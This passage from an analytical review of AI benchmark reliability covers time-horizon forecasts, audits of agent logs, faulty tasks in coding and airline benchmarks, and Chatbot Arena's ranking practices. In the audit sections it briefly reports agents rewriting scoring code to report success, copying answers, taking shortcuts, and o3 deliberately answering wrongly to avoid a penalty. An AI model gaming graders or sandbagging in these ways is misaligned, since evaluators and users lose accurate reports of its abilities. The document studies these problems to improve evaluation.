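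Those multiples partly reflect the forecasts, which extrapolate from a general index of AI capability. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is still 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the charts suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two ranges of task length, and with METR's formula we can work out rough horizons from them. The last two rows of this table take the geometric midpoint of each range as the task's length:

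| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. If that is right, METR's chart and Naam's criticism could both be accurate, since the chart's headline figure uses the 50% horizon and Naam's figure uses the 80% horizon. However, two points per curve are too few to test the formula, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

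The remaining gap depends heavily on whose time we count. OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take humans, presumably people who know the company's systems, whereas METR's contractors start without that familiarity. Naam mentions estimates that an expert can be up to ten times as fast. If contractors needed five times as long as OpenAI's researchers, the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would be 11 hours in METR's units, not far below its measurements of the best models. At 80% success, OpenAI's 16 minutes would become 80 minutes, and METR's figure for Mythos Preview would still be three times as long. So differences in human speed might explain much of the gap at 50%, but they don't seem to explain all of it at 80%.

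Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" would depend on the mix of these tasks, even within one company.

In its replies to common objections, METR concedes most of what critics say about tidy tasks. It says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate a job, because most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. The main disagreement is over forecasts. If untidy work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, it delays when AI can do that work but leaves the growth rate unchanged. If the factor is growing, as Naam believes, forecasts based on the trend will be increasingly wrong.

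METR has since begun to add some of the missing work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

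## Audits of agent logs and graded answers

METR could not have learned from a pass rate alone that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks. In an audit, reviewers read the log, which records the agent's instructions and tools, every step it took, and the answer it submitted. They also check whether the task was possible and the official answer was correct, then grade the result again. The new grade can be higher or lower.

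### Causes that raise or lower a score

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared what they found with published reports from METR, AISI and other evaluators. Their catalogue includes these causes of misleading scores:

| Cause | Effect on score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers found online | Raises it | Agents in a cybersecurity test found articles that contained the exact answers |
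| Shortcuts | Raises it | An agent "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the code |
| Grader faults | Raises it | Agents exploited bugs in the scoring code, or rewrote it to report success |
| Missing tools | Lowers it | Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| Strict graders | Lowers it | Narrow limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy |
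| Refusals | Lowers it | Models declined to carry out a cyberattack, and the grader counted this as inability |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty |

A refusal makes the score wrong if the evaluation is meant to measure what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, but it is a correct result if the aim is to measure what an ordinary user would get.

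Even a trivial agent can exploit some grader faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested one that returned empty responses to every request. It passed 38% of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, and outperformed an agent that used GPT-4o. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes those tasks without knowing the rules. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it, and seven had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task.

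### Four principles for reading logs

Someone who reads a few logs to check whether the agent cheated will probably find something suspicious. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles to make such checks more disciplined.

Auditors should first decide which conclusion they want to check, because this determines how much proof they need. Suppose an agent deletes a database in 10 of 10,000 runs. A language model that judges the logs catches nine of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, so it flags about 109 runs. People can read 109 logs and confirm the nine deletions, which is enough to establish that the agent is dangerous. But an auditor who calculated the deletion rate by counting every flagged run as a deletion would overstate it about elevenfold.

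The logs must also contain everything the judgement depends on. A reviewer can't tell whether a shortcut broke the rules without seeing all the instructions the agent received.

Auditors also need to check the labels. They write a rubric (a step-by-step procedure for classifying a log), refine it on sample logs, and then have people check the results on logs that weren't used to refine it. They should report the judge's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases it flagged).

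Auditors should compare how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. Cheating that occurs only in failed runs hasn't raised the score. To measure how closely a behaviour is associated with success, auditors can divide the success rate of runs with the behaviour by the success rate of runs without it. This risk ratio doesn't establish that the behaviour caused the difference in success rates.

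### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to 13 models on the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow the airline's written policy. Their main measure was pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all five of five tries, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is

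C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. This is a strict standard. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each try has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

The audit began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time, and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Kirgis and colleagues used these to develop a rubric, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it to the logs, and then checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty:

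- in nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the policy said the agent couldn't cancel;
- in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, for example about which reservation to cancel;
- in eight, there was a fault in the database, a tool or the grader, such as a flight with two different dates.

Without these tasks, average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

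### How far the exclusions selected on the outcome

The doubling follows almost automatically from the choice of tasks to exclude. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks adds up to 10.4, and an average of 40.0% over the remaining 25 adds up to 10.0, so the 25 excluded tasks contributed only 0.4, an average of 1.6%. Removing half the tasks will always roughly double the average if agents almost never pass that half, whether those tasks are faulty or merely hard.

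This matters because the search started from failures, and the rubric allowed the judges to flag a task only if the run had failed. A hard but fair task was therefore more likely to be suspected of a fault than an easy one, and the search would have missed faults that helped agents pass. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent might be able to pass some of the 25 remaining tasks.

Still, many of the faults are real regardless of the scores. A flight can't have two dates, and we would expect near-zero scores on a task with a wrong official answer. After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues also learned that a team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. The two teams agreed on 82% of all tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance. If we exclude only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged, average pass^5 is between 33% and 35%. If we keep the eight ambiguous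 tasks, because real customers are often unclear too, and exclude the rest of Kirgis and colleagues' list, the average is about 31%. So the score was probably too low, but how much too low depends on debatable judgements about what counts as a fault.

An earlier audit found a smaller increase. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an agent using GPT-4o had a pass^5 of 18.0% on all 50 tasks, 26.5% after tasks with wrong official answers were removed, and 29.0% after tasks with faulty customer instructions were also removed. These percentages match 9 reliably solved tasks out of 50, 34 and 31, so the score rose only because there were fewer tasks.

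In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) read the policy before any logs to avoid starting from failures. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. The airline policy in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, had 15 loopholes, meaning points where a competent agent could defend more than one action. For example, it allowed compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents usually took this to mean that the customer had to change or cancel first, but the official answers to two tasks were based on a different reading. Only 1 of 24 runs on those tasks passed.

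Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. This count still depends partly on outcomes, because Cao looked for affected tasks among those with at least one failure in 12 runs, but that filter is much weaker than requiring nearly every agent to fail. Three models succeeded in 37% of runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the rest. The gap was 32 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 5 for each of the others. Cao argues that difficulty can't explain this pattern, since hard tasks should hurt the strongest model least. But all three models scored between 32% and 43% on the affected tasks, so GPT-5's gap is larger mainly because it did better on the other tasks, and seven tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion about the difference.

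The next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of Cao's. It left the policy unchanged and gave opposite official answers to two tasks that depend on the same unclear clause. Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead, which would also resolve the ambiguity for future tasks.

### Models with equal scores and different failures

Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to see how agents fail. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent for something the policy forbids. A model judge counted the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

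With only 13 tasks, the exact ratio is uncertain, but the scores don't show a difference that an airline would care about. How much it matters depends on how many customers are pushy. If one in ten is, an agent that gives in to 5% of pushy customers will grant improper requests to 0.5% of all customers, and an agent that gives in to 20% will grant them to 2%.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

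OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

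OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, tests and models' attempts. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, as did AI agents supervised by a researcher.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
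|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that the filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 249 by engineers, 200 by supervised agents |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 87% or 70% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | At least 34.1% or 27.4% |

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to SWE-bench Verified tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. The shares of faulty tasks in the whole benchmarks are minimums because engineers didn't review the other tasks.

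Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were tests that rejected correct solutions. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A correct fix that used a different name would fail.

But a model that remembers the original fix would know the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In further tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. Tests that reject correct solutions thus lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers and increase the advantage of those that have. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. However,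 the evidence of contamination includes OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI has since retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which covered all of SWE-bench Pro and judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is higher partly because it also counts tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI's engineers gave lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Without those tasks, the engineers' total is about 25%.

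The best models scored 80.3%, above the 75% that would be the maximum if all of that 25% were unsolvable. They must have passed some of those tasks by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering the answers or copying them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

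Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a less laborious alternative to reviewing every task by hand. The method uses statistics to find questions that unusually many models get wrong, has a language model assess them, and sends the most suspicious ones to people for review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. Correcting one benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The 84% is the method's precision, so it doesn't measure how many faults the method missed. Because the method looks for questions that models get wrong, it is also unlikely to find those that they pass too easily.

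### What maintainers would merge

Reviewers can also examine answers that passed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change. They weren't told which changes came from AI, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

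Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their predecessors, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with accepted changes on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Automatic test scores were on average 24 points higher than the adjusted maintainer scores.

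The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 changes. With a sample this small, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised changes that were already part of their projects, which would have made the human acceptance rate too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

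Maintainers rejected some AI changes because the code didn't fix the reported bug or broke other code, so the tests had passed incorrect work. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For those, the test result was correct about whether the code worked, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a prediction of what maintainers would accept.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Human programmers usually revise their work after a review, but the agents had a single attempt, and better prompts might have fixed many style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores is weak, as METR acknowledges, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically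 significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

OpenAI and METR found errors in opposite directions on the same benchmark, largely because they reviewed different kinds of results. OpenAI reviewed tasks that a model often failed and mostly found tests that were too strict, whereas METR reviewed changes that had passed and found tests that were too lenient for its purpose. METR also checked a small sample of failed changes, and maintainers thought the tests had rejected a valid change in only 1 of 27 tasks. That sample wasn't random, and a test that is too strict doesn't affect the result when the agent's solution is wrong anyway. To estimate the net error in a score, auditors would need random samples of both passes and failures, judged by the same standard.

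### Objections to log analysis

Writing better tasks and graders would reduce the need for audits, since some faults are visible before any agent runs, as Cao's work on the airline policy shows. But at least 82 faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified after a careful review. Kirgis and colleagues add that evaluators can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find, so they need logs to discover what their specifications missed.

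Most evaluations are meant to predict performance under conditions other than those tested, so it matters how an agent reaches the goal. An agent that copies a fix from the version history won't find one there for a new bug. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites research in which many coding agents passed by brittle trial and error, and such agents may fail if the task changes slightly. Some argue that outcomes are what matter, since an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has still reached it. This is largely right for a firm that will use the agent in exactly the tested conditions, as long as the route does no harm.

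The most practical objection is that model judges make mistakes and reading long logs is expensive. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better: it flagged 33 tasks, 24 of them correctly. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. These results support using model judges to choose which logs people read, but not to replace human reviewers. Human judgement isn't a perfect reference either, since the Amazon team disagreed with Kirgis and colleagues on nine of the 50 tasks.

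### Why a pattern in failed runs may not cause failure

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents take more steps when they fail, and suggested that stopping runs early could save computing time on attempts that would fail anyway. Stopping early would make sense if a long run were itself a sign that the agent was going wrong.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) re-examined how run length relates to success in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The paper then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and this was true of 63% of the tasks.

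Task difficulty is the omitted variable in the first comparison, because hard tasks take more steps and cause more failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks in 20 steps each and solves 90, then attempts 100 hard tasks in 60 steps each and solves 30. Its successful runs average 30 steps and its failed runs 55, although run length has no relation to success within either group. Long runs succeed a third as often as short ones, but stopping every run at 40 steps would prevent no failures and lose the 30 successes on hard tasks.

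The comparison within tasks omits a different variable, agent ability, since the agents that succeed may be more capable and also do more checking. Neither comparison measures the effect of the same agent taking more steps on the same task.

Other patterns in the logs have the same weakness. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents, and Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest monitoring runs for premature editing. But the agents also used different language models, and each agent tended to wait about equally long on every task. The logs therefore contain few cases of the same agent editing early on some tasks and late on others, which makes it hard to separate the effect of waiting from the quality of the model.

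Even a close reading of individual failures can leave their cause in doubt. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, though each needed only small changes to one file. They compared the best agents' attempts with the official fixes and concluded that in ten cases the agents had judged the code's structure poorly, for example by treating a symptom instead of the underlying fault. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that some of the tests may have rejected adequate solutions. Engineers would have to check whether each attempt fixed the reported bug, even if it differed from the official fix, to decide between these explanations.

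Evaluators can more easily determine whether reading the code before editing helps. They could run the same agent on the same tasks many times, instruct it to read first in a random half of the runs, and compare the success rates.

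## Evidence from leaderboards and release records

The audits of agent logs began with published scores. Leaderboards and launch documents contain many more, covering hundreds of models over several years, and researchers use them to track progress and compare developers. But developers and leaderboard operators choose which models to test and which results to publish, often after seeing the scores.

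### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which takes account of how strong each opponent was. If model A leads model B by d points, A's predicted chance of winning a vote between them is

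P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 10 points means that A wins about 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few contests.

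The operator lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To count these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta models were on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so some of these attributions may be wrong. Meta's share would also probably be smaller over a longer period that didn't lead up to one of its launches. In its published reply, the operator disputes many of the study's figures, but not the count of 27 Meta models.

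The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard also differed from the one Meta released. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the public version as a separate entry, but until then the score had correctly measured only a version that people couldn't download.

### The gain from publishing only the best variant

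A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this but give inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the size of the effect depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. That criticism is fair, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 requires only about 27.

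Singh and colleagues also submitted real models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Publishing the better of each pair instead of one at random would have raised the published score, on average, by about 9 points for the identical copies and 19 for the variants.

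Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise. But a developer with two entries still has an advantage over a developer with one, because it can choose the higher score. With 1,000 votes per model, the standard error of a score is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average, or 13 points with 3,000 votes each. Arena's estimate of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes is close to this.

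The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as new people vote. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes will fall to about 1 point after 30,000. Any real difference between the variants remains. Arena sees this as an advantage of private testing because it helps developers find their best model. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that it is positive if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

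Whether it is positive depends on the estimand. If we want to know which model Arena's voters prefer, choosing a variant by their votes produces a better model. If we use the score as a measure of general quality, this choice favours variants whose strengths appeal to those voters. The voters are also an unusual group, with a disproportionate share of software developers. Singh and colleagues mention a public sample of 33,000 Arena conversations in which dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none were about Chaucer.

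### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Developers also get data from these contests. A company that serves its model through its own connection to Arena sees every prompt the model receives. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its model's contests.

They estimated each group's share of the data from the contests its models took part in:

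| Group | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two | 61.4% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena replied that open models account for 40.9% of the contests, and that the study had left out models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues count those models in a separate category, and their two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

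Arena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests, whereas the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The leaderboard rules published in September 2025 under the site's previous name (LMArena, 2025) confirm that a public model's chance of selection rose with its score. A developer with a high score therefore received more data, which it could use to raise its next score.

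To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% of them taken from Arena. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

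Arena objects that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it uses a fixed set of questions and a machine judge. The two rankings correlate very closely (98.6%) among models with ordinary training, but that may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena prompts helps on similar prompts, but not how much a model would gain in actual Arena votes.

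Singh and colleagues also conclude that the gains don't generalise, because the copies' MMLU scores hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). However, practice at open conversation might improve a model's answers to users without raising its score on MMLU, which is a multiple-choice exam. The evidence that past prompts partly reveal future ones is stronger, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts in Cohere's records appeared again word for word in January 2025.

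### Retired models and changing prompts

Arena removes old models, which leaves gaps in the comparisons. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operator's public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of models in the two open groups.

The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model is unusually good at Russian but was retired before Russian prompts became common, its score will understate how well it would do now.

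Retiring one model can also distort the scores of the others. In a simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. Most early contests used the first kind, and most later ones used the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins over D still counted but the later losses never occurred, so B ranked too high.

Arena says it reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased however often it selects each model. Reweighting can correct for models that are rarely selected, but once Arena retires a model, there are no new votes to reweight.

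### What the operator has changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adopt some of them:

| Recommendation | Current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena gives them the results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
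| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Select models for contests so as to reduce uncertainty | Partly. Selection is usually uniform, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

The operator had denied that its policy on private tests was unstated, pointing to rules for unreleased models that it published in March 2024. It also promised to say explicitly that every provider could test several variants, and the September 2025 rules do. This makes access formally more equal. Large companies will still submit more variants because they develop more of them, and the effect on the ranking is the same whether smaller developers submit fewer because they lack permission, knowledge or spare models.

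Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another change, from 18 September 2025. When a developer releases a model that it had tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes address luck in the earlier score, but not a variant's real appeal to Arena's voters. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) has since added a rule that would have covered the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

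### Adjusting preference scores for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly formatted, even if a shorter one is more accurate. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the leaderboard, adds four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry regression. They are length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. In simplified form,

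log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β terms are the models' strengths after adjustment, each z is the difference between the two answers on one measure of style, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that an extra 20 tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. LMSYS then normalises the result to make the four effects comparable.

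Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale should win about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points.

The regressions also contain a clear example of omitted-variable bias. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists are presumably also longer, so the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length.

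The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The second, adjusted rank in each pair may not be more accurate. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational and that an unmeasured factor could affect both length and quality. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may give answers that are both longer and more often correct. The adjustment would then remove some of the model's real advantage along with the effect of padding. Length could also be a mediator, if users want the extra detail.

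LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate these possibilities. An experimenter could, for instance, have one model write a long and a short answer with the same content and see which voters choose. The regression also leaves out features such as flattery and tone, which a developer could still use to gain votes.

The operator has since tuned the adjustment for each use. In August 2025 it stopped applying the adjustment by default to its search leaderboard, where style affected votes differently. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests, and added terms for two other biases. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing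 to do with its quality.

### Models built on the same base

Researchers use leaderboards to study how abilities relate to each other, for example whether models that follow instructions well are better at mathematics. But hundreds of entries on a leaderboard of open models may be fine-tuned versions of a few base models, in which case they are not independent observations.

The first consequence is that the sample is smaller than it looks. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,500 models, made from 15 base models with 100 versions each, and the scores of two versions of the same base have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for clustered data gives

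effective sample size = 1,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 30

An analyst who treated the 1,500 models as independent would make the margin of error about seven times too small.

The base model can also be a confounder. If one base model is good at both following instructions and mathematics and another is bad at both, the two abilities will be correlated across the leaderboard, even if training a model to follow instructions does nothing for its mathematics.

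*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats the base model as a common cause of this kind. It analyses more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities. After controlling for the base model, it finds that general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

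Controlling for the base model removes an important alternative explanation, but the inferred direction of causation still depends on the assumed causal structure. Developers who fine-tune carefully may add both instruction data and mathematics problems, and controlling for the base model would not remove this kind of common cause. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on instruction data alone and check whether they get better at mathematics.

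Model size causes a similar problem. Larger models tend to score higher on everything, so a statistical search for hidden abilities can find little more than size. Kearns (2025) shows in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the usual factor models, which psychologists developed for human abilities, have this problem. In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some random error. On data from the same leaderboard, it fitted better than a factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws.

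Better prediction is good evidence that separating size from ability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimated abilities are real causes. Size also accounts for only part of what models with a shared base have in common, since two base models of the same size may have had very different training data.

### What developers leave out of launch documents

Developers usually launch a model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes benchmarks as central to marketing. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI.

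Selective reporting can make a table of benchmark results misleading even if every number in it is correct. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each scores higher on 10 by chance. If one developer reports only the 10 benchmarks where its model scored higher, the table will show that model ahead on every benchmark.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways researchers can inflate results, including reporting only the benchmarks on which their model wins. Its best examples from launch documents concern the choice of comparison. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 although the more capable GPT-4 Turbo was available. Google compared a Gemini score on GSM8K, based on a majority vote over 32 answers, with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting. Readers could spot these choices because the documents named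 the rival model or described the method.

A benchmark that a developer ran and then dropped leaves no such trace. Leech and colleagues say they offer proof that questionable practices exist, but no estimate of how common they are. The nearest figure they cite comes from another field, where 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats standard methods for solving certain equations compared it with a weak method. AI developers have an obvious incentive to drop unfavourable benchmarks, but there is little evidence that they regularly do so.

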